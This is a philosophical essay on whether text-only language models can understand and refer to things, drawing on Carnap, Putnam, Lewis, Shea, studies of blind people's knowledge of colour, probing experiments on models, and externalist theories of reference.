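Rudolf Carnap was more hopeful about structure. In *The Logical Structure of the World*, also from 1928, he imagined a railway map with no station names. The map shows which stations have a line between them, but not how far apart they are. You could still work out which station is which by finding the junction where the most lines meet, then looking at its neighbours and their connections. If you still couldn't tell two stations apart, you could add another relation, such as the telephone lines between towns. Carnap thought that science could in principle identify every object in this way.

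The map works because its reader knows that the lines stand for railway track. If they could stand for any relation, the same drawing would fit any set of the right number of towns, or of any other objects. Carnap noticed this difficulty near the end of the book. He proposed to allow only relations that are in some sense natural and that we can experience, rather than arbitrary lists of pairs.

David Lewis made naturalness central to his 1984 answer to Putnam. He held that some properties and relations mark real similarities in the world while others are gerrymandered, and that the right interpretation of a language best combines making its sentences true with assigning natural properties to its predicates. Putnam's standard response to such proposals was that they only add sentences to our theory. If we say that "cat" refers to whatever causes our use of the word, or to the most natural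 candidate, he can reinterpret "causes" and "natural" along with everything else. Lewis replied that this misunderstands the constraint, which is that the interpretation must be natural, whether or not anyone has a theory that says so.

Lewis seems to be right about that. But naturalness doesn't always single out one interpretation, as the table shows. Suppose M is the oldest of the three people, T is next and S is the youngest. The pairs in the third row are then the pairs related by "older than", which is about as natural as "taller than". To rule that row out, the language needs more words that are linked to height, such as "ruler", "ceiling" and "trousers". This favours large systems with many connected concepts. Naturalness also helps more with "heavier than" than with "postage stamp", since the difference between stamps and other pieces of paper is presumably not a natural one.

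Søgaard replies to Newman's objection as it applies to language models. He says that a match between a model's representations and what they refer to isn't trivial, because the distance measure is fixed as cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. He also says the objection doesn't apply to world models, which he defines as networks of concepts that cover much of everyday life and have some interpretable relations. These relations correspond to recognisable dimensions such as distance in space, distance in time, or being a kind of something.

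The fixed measure stops researchers from inventing a new way of comparing vectors for each pair of words until they get the pattern they hoped for. But Newman was concerned with the freedom to choose a relation among the things themselves. For any fixed table of distances between the vectors for cities, some relation among the actual cities matches it perfectly. Interpretability excludes such made-up relations, but it could mean two things. If it means that people find the relations easy to interpret, the content seems to come from the interpreters. If it means that the relations match real ones like distance in space, then Søgaard is relying on natural relations, as Carnap and Lewis did.

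A better version of his reply relies on prediction. A made-up relation has to list its pairs one at a time, so a match on the first fifty cities gives no reason to expect a match on the fifty-first. Søgaard emphasises that researchers can learn simple linear mappings from a model's vectors to other spaces, such as representations of images. The experiments on structural correspondence test whether a mapping fitted to some words also works for words the researchers held back. If it does, the match can't be of Newman's trivial kind. The model may still never use the match that the researchers found.

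The philosopher Nicholas Shea addresses this gap in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) by requiring a structural correspondence to be *exploitable*. The system has to respond systematically to the relation among its representations, and the corresponding relation among the things represented has to matter for what the system does. One of his main examples is the rat's hippocampus, where certain cells fire when the rat is in certain places. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, and the rat seems to use this to plan a route. If the sizes of the cells also happened to match the distances between the places, that correspondence would not count, because nothing in the brain responds to those differences in size. Shea adds that a correspondence must explain the system's success directly, not by way of some other correspondence.

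Søgaard argues that language models meet these conditions. They use the relations among their vectors to draw inferences, for example by adding and subtracting vectors to complete analogies. He also cites studies in which models performed better the more closely their structure matched that of other languages or of databases of facts. Frances Egan has objected to Shea's account that which explanation counts as direct seems to be a pragmatic matter, since we could mention many correlations and tend to choose the simplest. If she is right, our interests help to determine what a system represents.

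This worry applies to language models. Suppose a model's vectors for cities match the map of Europe, and the model answers questions about travel well. One explanation is that the vectors correspond to distances between cities. Another is that they correspond to patterns in what people write about cities, which in turn corresponds to the distances. On the second explanation, the match with geography is indirect and would fail Shea's test. The studies that Søgaard cites don't decide between the two, because they compare models with other languages and databases, which are also products of what people write. And if a model's success consists only in predicting the next token, the relations that matter to that success may all be relations among tokens.

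### What Merrill and colleagues proved

The permutation argument is about what the relations among symbols would determine if a learner had all of them, but text might not supply them all. Bender and Koller raised this possibility with a second example, a learner that reads a vast amount of computer code but never sees any of it run. One reply is that code contains tests, which programmers usually expect to pass, so a learner could begin to work out what "=" does from "x = 3; assert x == 3". In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues asked how much an ideal learner could work out from assertions like this.

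In their model, every valid expression of a language has a value that depends only on the surrounding text. The learner can ask an "oracle", an imaginary source that never makes mistakes, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, but it can ask nothing else. Real text provides much less information than the oracle does. The learner succeeds if it can compute a representation of each expression that lets it tell, without consulting the oracle again, whether any two expressions have the same value in any context where both are valid.

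Their first theorem is a positive result for languages in which an expression has the same value wherever it is valid, as "2+6" does in simple arithmetic. The proof is a short program. To represent an expression, it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, queries the oracle on whether each one equals the expression, and stops at the first that does. That string's position in the order is the representation. The search must end because the expression itself is on the list. Two expressions get the same number exactly when they have the same value.

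Their second theorem is negative, and concerns languages in which the value of an expression can change with its context, as the value of a variable does. They constructed a family of small languages based on the programming language Python, each with its own hidden number M, which may be infinite. The programs contain a function that checks whether a written number n is less than M. Suppose a learner has asked about values of n up to 1,000, and each time the function had the same value as "True". Then M could be infinite or 1,001. The learner will form the same representations either way, but the function has different values in the two languages when n is 1,001. However many questions the learner asks before it stops, some finite M would have produced the same answers as an infinite one, so no single procedure succeeds for the whole family.

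The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The learner must make no errors for any n, however large. If n had an upper limit, a learner could find M by repeatedly halving the range, which would take about twenty questions for a limit of one million. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages. They expect English would, if anything, be harder to learn this way, since what a word like "that" refers to can depend on circumstances the text doesn't mention.

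The difficulty in the second theorem comes from having finite evidence about an infinite range of cases, and it isn't limited to learners who only have text. Someone who could run the programs a thousand times and watch the results, and then had to stop, would be just as unable to tell 1,001 from infinity. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that understanding needs grounding, though people sometimes cite it as a proof.

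Both theorems are also about sameness of value. In the arithmetic language, a successful learner represents "2+6" and "8" by the same position on a list. If every expression equal to 8 became equal to 5, and vice versa, the oracle would give the same answers. So even complete success leaves reference as undetermined as it is in Putnam's argument. Merrill and colleagues accept that a system without grounding plainly lacks meaning if meaning consists in identifying things in the world. They asked instead whether such a system could reproduce the relations among expressions, and proved that it can for the simplest languages.

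### What internal understanding would lose

A system's inferences are no worse if nothing settles what its words refer to. It can conclude that Ana is taller than Cleo from "Ana is taller than Ben" and "Ben is taller than Cleo", and the conclusion follows under all six assignments in the table. It can still paraphrase, spot contradictions, and say what would be true if Ben grew. The permutation argument can't count against any of these abilities, because it leaves every relation among the sentences unchanged. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, compare a word to an index in a codebook that a community shares. On their account, text contains the indices and the relations among them, and a model without senses has to infer the content of each entry from its neighbours. Such a model could know the codebook's structure very well.

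If only relations among symbols fixed what they refer to, a thinker could still contradict herself, but she could hardly get the facts wrong. If she accepts the three true sentences about height and also says that Cleo is taller than Ana, she contradicts herself whatever the names refer to. But suppose she consistently reverses the order, with Cleo tallest and Ana shortest. She seems mistaken, but if "Cleo" could just as well refer to T and "Ana" to S, everything she says is true. She is mistaken only if something settles that "Cleo" refers to the short one. Without that, a consistent system could hardly be wrong about anything except how many things there are, and it would deserve little credit for being right.

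This is a serious loss, since we value understanding partly because it can get things right. A system could still correct its beliefs to make them consistent with one another, but it could not correct them to fit the facts, because they would not be about any particular facts.

Putnam's argument was about human language, though, and he didn't think that adding perception would block it, because the permuted interpretation also preserves the truth value of every sentence that reports an observation. If people's words refer to definite things anyway, something other than the relations among their representations must fix what those words refer to, perhaps natural relations, the causal history of the words, or what people do with the things around them. A critic would then have to show that a text-only model lacks all of these, which the permutation argument can't establish. If people's words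 don't refer to definite things either, then genuine understanding can't require definite reference, unless people have never genuinely understood anything.

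## What blind people and text-only models learn about colour and other perceived things

The learner in the permutation argument already had every relation among her symbols, but a real learner has to acquire them. For colours and other things we perceive, it isn't obvious that words could supply those relations. John Locke thought that a person born blind might learn to say that marigolds are yellow and still suppose that "yellow" was a kind of texture. Psychologists have tested people blind from birth on such questions for decades, and computer scientists now ask similar ones about language models.

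An experiment might show that a learner has recovered the relations between colours, so that her concept of red is closer to her concept of orange than to her concept of green. It might also show that she has usable knowledge and can reach correct conclusions about cases nobody has described to her. It is harder to test whether her words refer to the colours, because the usual test is to show someone a thing and ask what colour it is, and neither a blind person nor a text-only model can do this.

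### A blind child who looked with her hands

The classic study is Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman's book *Language and Experience* (1985), which follows a girl called Kelli, blind from birth. When she was about three, they told her to "look up", and she raised her hands and kept her head still, while blindfolded sighted children of the same age turned their faces upwards. When they told her she could touch a table but not look at it, she only tapped it. When they then said she could look at it, she ran her hands all over it. For Kelli, looking at something meant exploring it, which she did with her hands.

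Landau and Gleitman thought that grammar helped Kelli separate "look" from "touch". People say "look how I do it" but not "touch how I do it", so the sentences around a verb carry information about what kind of verb it is. But Kelli also had things within reach while her mother talked about them. Her "look" was connected to perception, though not to vision, so her use of it is poor evidence that words don't need such a connection.

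Colour words are a better test, because touch and hearing give no direct access to colour. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) describes what Landau and Gleitman found about Kelli, a blind child. At four, she knew that physical objects have colours, that mental ones don't, and that people can perceive colour only with their eyes. She also knew that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green. Kelli was only one child, and she could have memorised the facts about dogs and milk. But she had also worked out what sort of property colour is, which goes beyond Locke's blind man with his marigolds.

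### What blind adults know about animals

Kim and colleagues tested this kind of knowledge in 20 adults blind from birth, 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and 35 sighted people online. They chose animals because each kind has several typical, stable physical features, such as size, shape, texture and colour. Participants received the animals' names on cards, in Braille or print, and ranked some of the animals by size and height. They also sorted 30 animals into piles, once by shape, once by skin texture and once by colour.

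The average rankings of the blind and sighted groups were nearly identical, but individuals differed more. A sighted person's ranking by size agreed with the online group's ranking 81% of the time on average, and a blind person's only 50% of the time. In the sorting task, the two groups' piles correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but at only 0.35 for colour, where 1 is perfect agreement. Sighted people put polar bears, sheep and swans together as white animals, and pigs with flamingos as pink ones, but the blind group's piles showed no such pattern.

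This is surprising if blind people learn about appearance mainly by remembering what sighted people tell them. Sighted participants found colour by far the easiest feature to put into words. They could label a pile "black and white", whereas their descriptions of shapes were long and varied from person to person. If blind people learned mainly from such descriptions, the blind participants should have done best on colour and worst on shape.

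Kim and colleagues think that blind people instead infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. If you know that robins are birds, you can work out that they have wings and feathers, but not that they have red breasts. The participants' mistakes fit this explanation. Asked which of a wolf, a gorilla and a bear has the most different shape, most sighted people chose the wolf, while most blind people chose the gorilla. About a third of the blind group said that elephants have fur, and half said that hippos do, which they might have inferred from knowing that mammals are usually furry. Inference was more accurate than sight for sharks, whose scales are too fine to see easily. More than half of the blind group said that sharks have scales, compared with a fifth of the sighted group.

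Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) questioned the conclusion about language in a reply titled *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*. People who can see a polar bear have little reason to mention that it is white, so even a colour that is easy to name may not come up often. If so, the result for colour shows only that blind people hear too few useful descriptions, not that they neglect the ones they hear. Kim and colleagues had considered this possibility, but knew of no evidence for it at the time.

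They also could not exclude an explanation that Locke himself suggested. A blind person who hears that a statue is round can connect "round" with things she has held, but if she hears that it is white, she can only link one word to another. On this explanation, the participants did worst on colour because it was the one feature they had never perceived in any way, which is what a believer in grounding would predict.

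### Reasoning about colours nobody has described

A later study makes Locke's explanation less convincing. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, asked blind and sighted people for a common colour of various objects, and then how likely two objects of the same kind were to have the same colour. Trott describes the results in the post *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*. Sighted people agreed with one another about particular colours more than blind people did. All the sighted participants called bananas yellow, but only about half of the blind participants did. On the second question, both groups answered that two bananas or two stop signs are likely to be the same colour and that two pairs of trousers are not.

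The blind participants could also explain their answers. They said that a banana's colour comes from its nature or the way it grows, while the colour of a manufactured object depends on what people want it for. Their inferences about invented objects were similar to those of sighted people too, so they weren't just recalling facts. Even their mistakes made sense. Some thought that polar bears were black, because black absorbs heat and the bears live somewhere cold. (Polar bears do have black skin under their white fur.)

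*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025) extended this work to how colourful things are. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people how many colours each of 60 named artefacts was likely to have. The artefacts came in pairs of similar shape, such as a book of fairy tales and an instruction manual. In each pair, having many colours would help only one of the objects do its job. Individual blind people's estimates correlated at 0.59 on average with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Sighted people explained their estimates for the fairy tales by mentioning books they owned, while a blind participant said that such books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention.

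These two studies provide good evidence of usable knowledge, and of what this report calls internal understanding. The participants drew conclusions about new cases, gave reasons, and applied a general idea of why things have the colours they do. But most of that knowledge concerns colour in general, and a person can understand very well what colours do without knowing much about any one of them. If we swapped red with green throughout someone's beliefs, she would still be right that two stop signs probably match, and that a fairy-tale book has more colours than a manual.

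Blind people generally know that red is closer to orange than to green. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people who lost their sight early also share sighted people's intuition that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly. So language seems able to convey even an association that few people ever state, though vision seems to strengthen it.

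People can also know a fact about colour without relying on it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a 2007 study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but didn't use colour to sort the fruits and vegetables into groups. They knew that bananas are yellow, but this played little part in how they thought about bananas. On a conceptual role theory, this makes their concept of a banana different from a sighted person's.

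### Colours and directions in language models

The early experiments on models tested whether they could learn the relations among colours from text. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues took the vectors that several text-only models, including BERT, assign to colour words. They compared the distances between these vectors with distances in CIELAB, a standard colour space in which colours that look alike are close together. The two sets of distances matched much better than chance would predict, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. They also found that a linear mapping could partly predict a colour's position in CIELAB from its vector.

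The models recovered this relation, but that leaves open whether they could use it. A circle of colours also might not identify any particular colour. If you know only which colours are neighbours, you can rotate the whole circle so that "red" takes the place of yellow and "yellow" the place of green, and the same colours will still be neighbours. Other facts about colour rule out such a rotation. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, and people can distinguish more shades in some parts of the circle than in others. A learner would therefore need a fairly detailed map of the colours to single out red.

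Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) went further and tested whether a model could use such a map. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 models a few examples in the prompt. In some prompts, a row of numbers with a 1 near one end represented an object in a simple world and was labelled "left". Other prompts paired colour words with RGB codes, the three numbers that tell a screen how much red, green and blue light to produce. Patel and Pavlick checked whether a model that had seen examples of some words could apply other words from the same family, such as "right" after seeing only "left". The smaller models mostly couldn't, but the largest GPT-3 model often could.

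Many web pages list colour names beside RGB codes, so GPT-3 might have been remembering them. Patel and Pavlick therefore also rotated the whole arrangement, so that each word went with the wrong point but the relations among the words stayed the same. GPT-3 could still learn the mapping, but it did much worse when they assigned words to points at random, which destroyed the relations. So GPT-3 had learned relations among the words that it could apply to a new arrangement. This looks like usable knowledge, and it fits Carnap's railway map fairly well, because a few labelled points helped GPT-3 to locate the rest, as a few labelled stations would on the map.

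But the rotated version also gives critics an argument. GPT-3 used "north" for east about as readily as for north, because it followed the examples. Its performance doesn't show that either meaning was the correct one for the model before it was given the examples. The "world" in these experiments also consisted of text.

### A board game and a map of the world

Board games let researchers control everything a model reads. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on lists of moves from about 20 million randomly generated games of Othello, in which players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip their opponent's. The model received one token per move, with no rules and no information that there was a board. After training, its most probable next move was illegal only about once in 10,000 predictions. It wasn't just recalling memorised games, because when every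 game starting with a particular one of the four possible first moves was left out of training, the model still almost always predicted legal moves in those games.

They trained probes, which are small networks that predict some fact from a model's internal states. The probes could classify a square as empty, black or white with an error rate of about 2%. When the researchers changed the model's internal states so that the probe would report a different disc on some square, the model's predictions mostly became moves that were legal on the altered board. Neel Nanda later found that much simpler, linear probes worked if they were trained to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's instead of black from white.

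The intervention makes this experiment more informative than the colour studies. A probe alone might find information that the model never uses, but the intervention showed that the model's choice of moves depended on its internal board. The correspondence therefore seems to meet Shea's requirement that the system itself exploit it.

Othello is also an unusually clear example of what relations between moves leave undetermined. The starting position looks the same, colours included, if you flip the board along either diagonal or turn it half-way round, so the four possible first moves are equivalent. If you renamed all the squares by one of these flips, every legal game would turn into another legal game, so the model could not learn from any list of moves which corner of an actual board a token stands for. This hardly matters for playing Othello, because the game is an abstract object, and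 most people would say that someone who had mastered it under mirrored names had mastered Othello. It would matter a good deal if the tokens stood for real places, such as streets.

In 2024, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark published work applying the same method to real places. They gave Llama-2 models, which are trained on text alone, the names of tens of thousands of places, and fitted a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude. In the largest model, the probe explained about 90% of the variation for places left out of the fitting, so the match isn't trivial in the way Newman described. However, the researchers supplied labelled coordinates to fit the probe. Their result shows that the map can be found in the model, but is weaker evidence about whether the model uses it when asked for directions to Lyon.

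### Matching two systems without a dictionary

Rishi Jha and colleagues showed in 2025 that no labels may be necessary to match two systems of vectors. They worked with embedding models, which turn a whole passage of text into one vector so that a search engine can find similar passages. Two such models normally produce incompatible vectors. Given many vectors from each model, but no case of the same passage in both, they trained a translator to satisfy three demands:

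- Translated vectors should look like genuine vectors of the other model, so that a second network can't tell them apart.
- Translating a vector there and back should return the original.
- The distances among a group of vectors should survive translation.

The best translations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the other model's own vectors for the same passages, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. For some pairs of models, the translator matched more than 8,000 shuffled vectors without a mistake. Someone who stole only the vectors from a database could use this method to learn what the documents were about.

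This is a stronger version of the result by Lample and colleagues on word vectors in different languages. Søgaard argues from such results that language models must have learned more than inferential semantics. People can use the models to extract a bilingual dictionary without example translations, which he says would be impossible if the models had learned only inferential semantics.

That doesn't seem to follow. English and German speakers draw similar inferences about dogs, so models of the two languages could match even if they had learned only inferences. Most of Jha and colleagues' models learned from text, so their experiment mostly matches one record of what people write with another. Søgaard has better evidence in studies that match language models with image models, because an image model's vectors depend on what was in front of a camera. Xie and Alanwar report that larger vision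 and language models measure distances between data points in increasingly similar ways. Even then, the researchers, not the models, join the two systems. Whether such a match could amount to reference depends on the arguments about natural relations and exploitation in the previous section.

### What text-only models get wrong

The experiments described so far covered domains where text does well. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested a much wider range with about 4,442 words that thousands of people had already rated on 18 scales. Seven scales measured properties not tied to any particular sense or action, such as how exciting or how concrete "flower" is. Six measured how much people experience a thing through each sense, and five measured how much they experience it by acting with parts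 of the body, such as the hands or torso. GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained only on text, rated the words on the same scales, as did GPT-4 and Gemini, which were also trained on images.

To see how human-like each model was, Xu and colleagues tested whether it agreed with individual people as well as they agreed with each other. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less well.

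| Model | Training | General scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Neither the text-only models nor Gemini, which was also trained on images, reached the human level on senses or actions, so images were clearly not enough. Xu and colleagues argue more specifically that images help. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales that are closely related to vision in people's ratings, such as how easy something is to picture. How closely a scale was related to vision accounted for about 70% of the differences in improvement, but only 26% for Gemini and PaLM. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Xu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also differ in many ways besides images, and the companies have published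 little about the training.

How much people experience flowers by smelling them is a fact about people that text could in principle report. A model that gets it wrong has therefore failed to recover a relation, as well as lacking a sense of smell. Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the especially poor results on actions: people seldom write about which parts of the body they use, or such knowledge depends more on having a body. The ratings can't establish which explanation is right.

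All four models are old. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tests 21 more recent ones on abstract concepts, such as justice, using a task in which people list the properties that come to mind. People's lists for abstract words are full of feelings, social situations and bodily states. The gap between people and models was large and consistent. But the paper also cites studies in which models approximated people's ratings of how words relate to feelings and the senses. So models may have information about the sensory and emotional aspects of concepts that they don't mention unprompted, a little like Connolly's participants with the colours of fruit.

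*The Grounding Gap* supports this reading with evidence from inside Google's Gemma models. It uses sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal states into simpler components, and finds some components related to senses, inner states and social life. Several of the models tested had presumably trained on images as well as text, so learning from words alone can't fully explain the gap.

A model that is given images doesn't necessarily rely on them. Xie and Alanwar gave vision-language models pictures and text that disagreed. An ideal observer would give more weight to whichever source was more reliable. The models did this too, but often much too weakly, and many of their answers just copied the text.

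### Whose perception was it?

Comparisons between blind people and text-only models have a confound, which is that people who could see wrote most of the text. A model's vectors put red near orange because millions of writers had looked at red and orange things. What Kelli learned about her dog also depended on people who could see. So the experiments show how much a learner can get without perceiving colour herself when others have perceived it and talked about it, but not what she could get from a language whose speakers had never seen anything. Nobody has trained a large model on text by people born blind, and even those authors would have learned their colour words from sighted people.

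Hauptman and colleagues also gave their questions about colourfulness to GPT-4. When asked to explain the number it had chosen for instruction manuals, it began "Most I've seen usually have a base color". GPT-4 hadn't seen any manuals, and had learned the phrase, and perhaps the estimate too, from people's explanations.

GPT-4's estimates correlated at 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people, lower than either human group's correlation with sighted people. For the differences within pairs, such as the fairy tales and the manual, its estimates correlated with those of blind people (0.6) but not reliably with those of sighted people (0.23). Hauptman and colleagues take this to mean that blind people and GPT-4 learn from language in partly different ways. They call their version of GPT-4 text-only, but Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4 had trained on images, so it isn't a clean case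 of learning from text alone.

Large models often do better than blind people on particular facts. GPT-4, for example, will describe aardvarks as brown and axolotls as pink. But it has had far more opportunity to memorise such things. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words by age 20, a thousand to a hundred thousand times fewer than a large language model. Hauptman and colleagues add that smaller models may call bananas green, because people mention a banana's colour more often when it is unusual. Blind people don't seem to make that mistake, so despite having less text to learn from, they apparently judge better which parts of it to believe.

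Blind people are also poor stand-ins for the dictionary learner because they have other senses. They can perceive size and shape by touch. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that blind people mimed animals and large objects less often than sighted people did, but mimed things they could handle no less often. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, blind and sighted people differed more about which birds are alike than about which places are alike. Living things nonetheless evoked distinct brain activity in the blind participants, so this organisation doesn't depend on having seen animals.

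Colour avoids most of this difficulty, but not all of it. A blind person knows from touch what it is like for a surface to have a quality that varies from place to place and that you can miss if you don't check. She can think of colour as something eyes detect, much as her fingers detect texture. A text-only model has no perceived quality to start from. If it has a concept of colour, even its idea of a perceptible property comes from words, and no experiment on blind people can show whether that is possible.

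Reference raises a different problem. Kelli couldn't have picked out the colour of her dog, and at four she presumably knew few of its relations to other colours. Yet most of us would say that she was talking about that colour when she called the dog golden, and that she would have been wrong if the dog had been black. Those few relations are probably not enough to explain this. More likely, her word referred to the colour because she had learned it from people who used it for things they could see.

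## Reference supplied by a community or by training

If Kelli's word "golden" referred to a colour because she had learned it from people who could see, then a speaker can refer to something she has never perceived by borrowing the word from people who have. Philosophers developed accounts of this borrowing for human speakers in the 1970s, and several have recently asked whether those accounts also cover text-only models.

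### Chains and deference

In Saul Kripke's account, parents name a baby and talk about the child to their friends, the friends talk to other people, and the name spreads as if along a chain. Someone at the far end hears about Richard Feynman and learns only that he is a famous physicist. That description fits many other people, and the speaker couldn't tell Feynman from his colleague Murray Gell-Mann. The speaker may not even remember who told him about Feynman. Kripke held that he still refers to Feynman, because the chain that brought him the name leads back to Feynman.

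Someone has to start the chain, either by pointing at the thing and naming it or by describing it. A new speaker joins by hearing the name from someone in the chain and intending to use it for the same thing. Kripke included the intention because he could hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to his pet aardvark. He would have got the word from other people, but he wouldn't be using it to talk about the emperor.

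In 1979 Tyler Burge described a similar dependence on other people for ordinary nouns. A man has many true beliefs about arthritis, including that he has had it in his wrists for years, but he tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the man accepts the correction. Because he defers to people who know the word better, he seems to have had a false belief about arthritis all along, not a true belief about some wider ailment. Burge then changed only how other people use the word, whereas Putnam's Twin Earth changed the liquid in the lakes. He imagined the same man, with the same body and history, in a community that uses "arthritis" for certain pains in the thigh as well. There the man's remark might be true, and it wouldn't be about arthritis.

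Neither account removes contact with the world altogether. They allow the contact to be somebody else's.

### The Peano case

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) used this tradition, known as semantic externalism, to argue that a language model's words can refer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye retell their central example with a speaker called Lucy, who has never heard of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. She reads on an unreliable web page that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. This is her only belief about him, and it is false, because Kurt Gödel proved it. When she repeats it to her maths teacher, she seems to be saying something false about Peano. It would be strange to reply that she had said something true about Gödel, or that she hadn't talked about anyone.

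Lucy refers to Peano without having met him or knowing anything true that would identify him. Mandelkern and Linzen say she can do this because she picked up the name from a community that uses it for Peano, and they point out that a model's training text also comes from that community. Bender and Koller described the octopus as receiving only the forms of words, but people have long used those forms to refer, and on an externalist view reference depends on that history. On this view, the octopus's inability to pick out a coconut need not stop it from referring to one, just as the man in the market place can refer to Feynman without being able to pick him out.

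This is also a possible answer to the permutation argument, since externalists don't think the relations among symbols determine what the symbols refer to.

The analogy with Lucy is incomplete, since she is plainly a member of the community whose word she borrows. Mandelkern and Linzen think membership might require some intention to speak as the community does. If so, they say, the intention must be very undemanding, and most speakers couldn't put it into words. They see no clear argument either way about whether a model can have it.

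### The source of the information

Kripke's account has trouble with names that change their bearer by accident. Gareth Evans gave the example of "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo mistook it for the name of the island. He meant to use it as his informants did, so by Kripke's rule we should still be referring to the mainland. Evans proposed instead that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information that speakers associate with it. Much of that information may be false, as long as most of it came from that source.

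In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever adapted this idea to machines. They thought that theories of reference were built around accidental features of human beings, such as our beliefs and intentions, and that we should remove these features before applying the theories to anything else. On their principle, a system can denote an object if that object is the dominant causal source of a set of information the system received in training. If we think of this information as a file with a name on it, the file can be full of mistakes and still be about Peano, as long as most of it came from him.

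Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has one vector for "Muhammad", a name that millions of people share. Either that vector has no dominant source, or its source is a famous boxer, in which case a chatbot that tells some other Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer. This objection is less damaging than it sounds, because Borchmann's reply about "bat" also applies here. Different contexts produce different states, which could belong to different files.

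Their deeper objection is that having a dominant cause doesn't make something about that cause. A lamp-post can be the dominant cause of a dent in a car, but the dent isn't about the lamp-post. Cappelen and Dever therefore need to explain what makes something in a model information and not merely an effect. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, suggests that a model's file on Peano consists of data about which words occur near his name. The name then refers to the dominant source of the human writers' information. This gives a definite answer, but one that depends mostly on the writers.

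The theory also has an awkward consequence for Lucy. All she has heard about "Peano" concerns a proof that Gödel produced, so Gödel could well be the dominant source of her information. A model trained on thousands of accurate pages about Peano would be better placed than she is to refer to him.

### Does borrowing a word take an intention?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that Lucy refers to Peano, but think Mandelkern and Linzen are wrong to drop Kripke's condition that someone who borrows a word must intend to defer. Without that intention, they say, the word gets a new referent or none. This is part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument that a language model's outputs are meaningless, because meaning requires intentions and models have none.

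Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is a speaker called Sita, who sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they assume she means the sports equipment. Most people would still judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention determines which kind of bat she was talking about, even though the other interpretation makes better sense to her audience. Hattiangadi and Schoubye then argue more generally that any string of letters could mean anything in some possible language, so a speaker always needs some attitude that ties her words to the conventions of one language.

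They count Sita as having the intention if a thought containing her concept of the animal leads her to speak, even if the intention isn't conscious. But they deny that models have anything similar. Developers train a model to predict tokens, and the same kind of network could process amino acid sequences or a fish's brain activity in the same way.

Sita's case is good evidence that a speaker's intention determines which of the established English meanings of "bat" she expresses, but it doesn't show that a word with only one established meaning loses it when the producer has no intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also discuss a variant in which Sita overhears the sentence and passes it on without knowing which sort of bat the speaker meant. They agree that the first speaker's intention then determines what she has reported. They can say that she intends to defer to that speaker, but the variant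 shows that a borrower may need to contribute very little.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account of unconscious intentions is also undemanding enough that a model might satisfy it. The model would need an internal state that corresponds to the animal, rather than the equipment, called a bat, and that state would have to cause the output. Interventions on the Othello model showed internal states with a similar causal role, though for discs on a board rather than bats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reply that a model's states are about nothing except tokens, but an externalist will want an argument for this that doesn't assume externalism is false.

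Koch grants that models have no mental states, and so no intentions, and asks why Kripke requires a speaker who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. He thinks the intention ensures that she will go on using the name for that thing. She needn't renew it each time, since people use names more or less automatically, but she has to avoid deciding to use the name differently. Koch argues that training does for a model what this intention does for a person, because developers build the model to use words as its training texts use them. If Kripke's condition was meant to exclude cases like his example of someone naming a pet aardvark "Napoleon", a model meets it because it can't decide to rename anything.

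Koch defends a claim about what the words in a model's output refer to, not about what the model itself refers to. Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* illustrates this difference with a neighbour who says "That deerhound is beautiful" about a wolfhound. She refers to the wolfhound, although her words refer to another breed.

Green agrees with Koch that models' words refer, but criticises his argument. If a speaker mentioned Barack Obama several times and then told us she had not intended to refer to anyone, we would begin to doubt that she had been referring to Obama, even though she never decided to use his name differently. Green also doubts that models use words just as they are used in the texts the models learned from. In some of those texts, a person describes a beach ball in front of her as red, or apologises, and he thinks a model may be unable to do either.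 This second criticism seems too strict. Koch's argument requires that a name keep standing for the same thing, not that people do all the same things with it, and Lucy's use of "Peano" also differs a good deal from a historian's.

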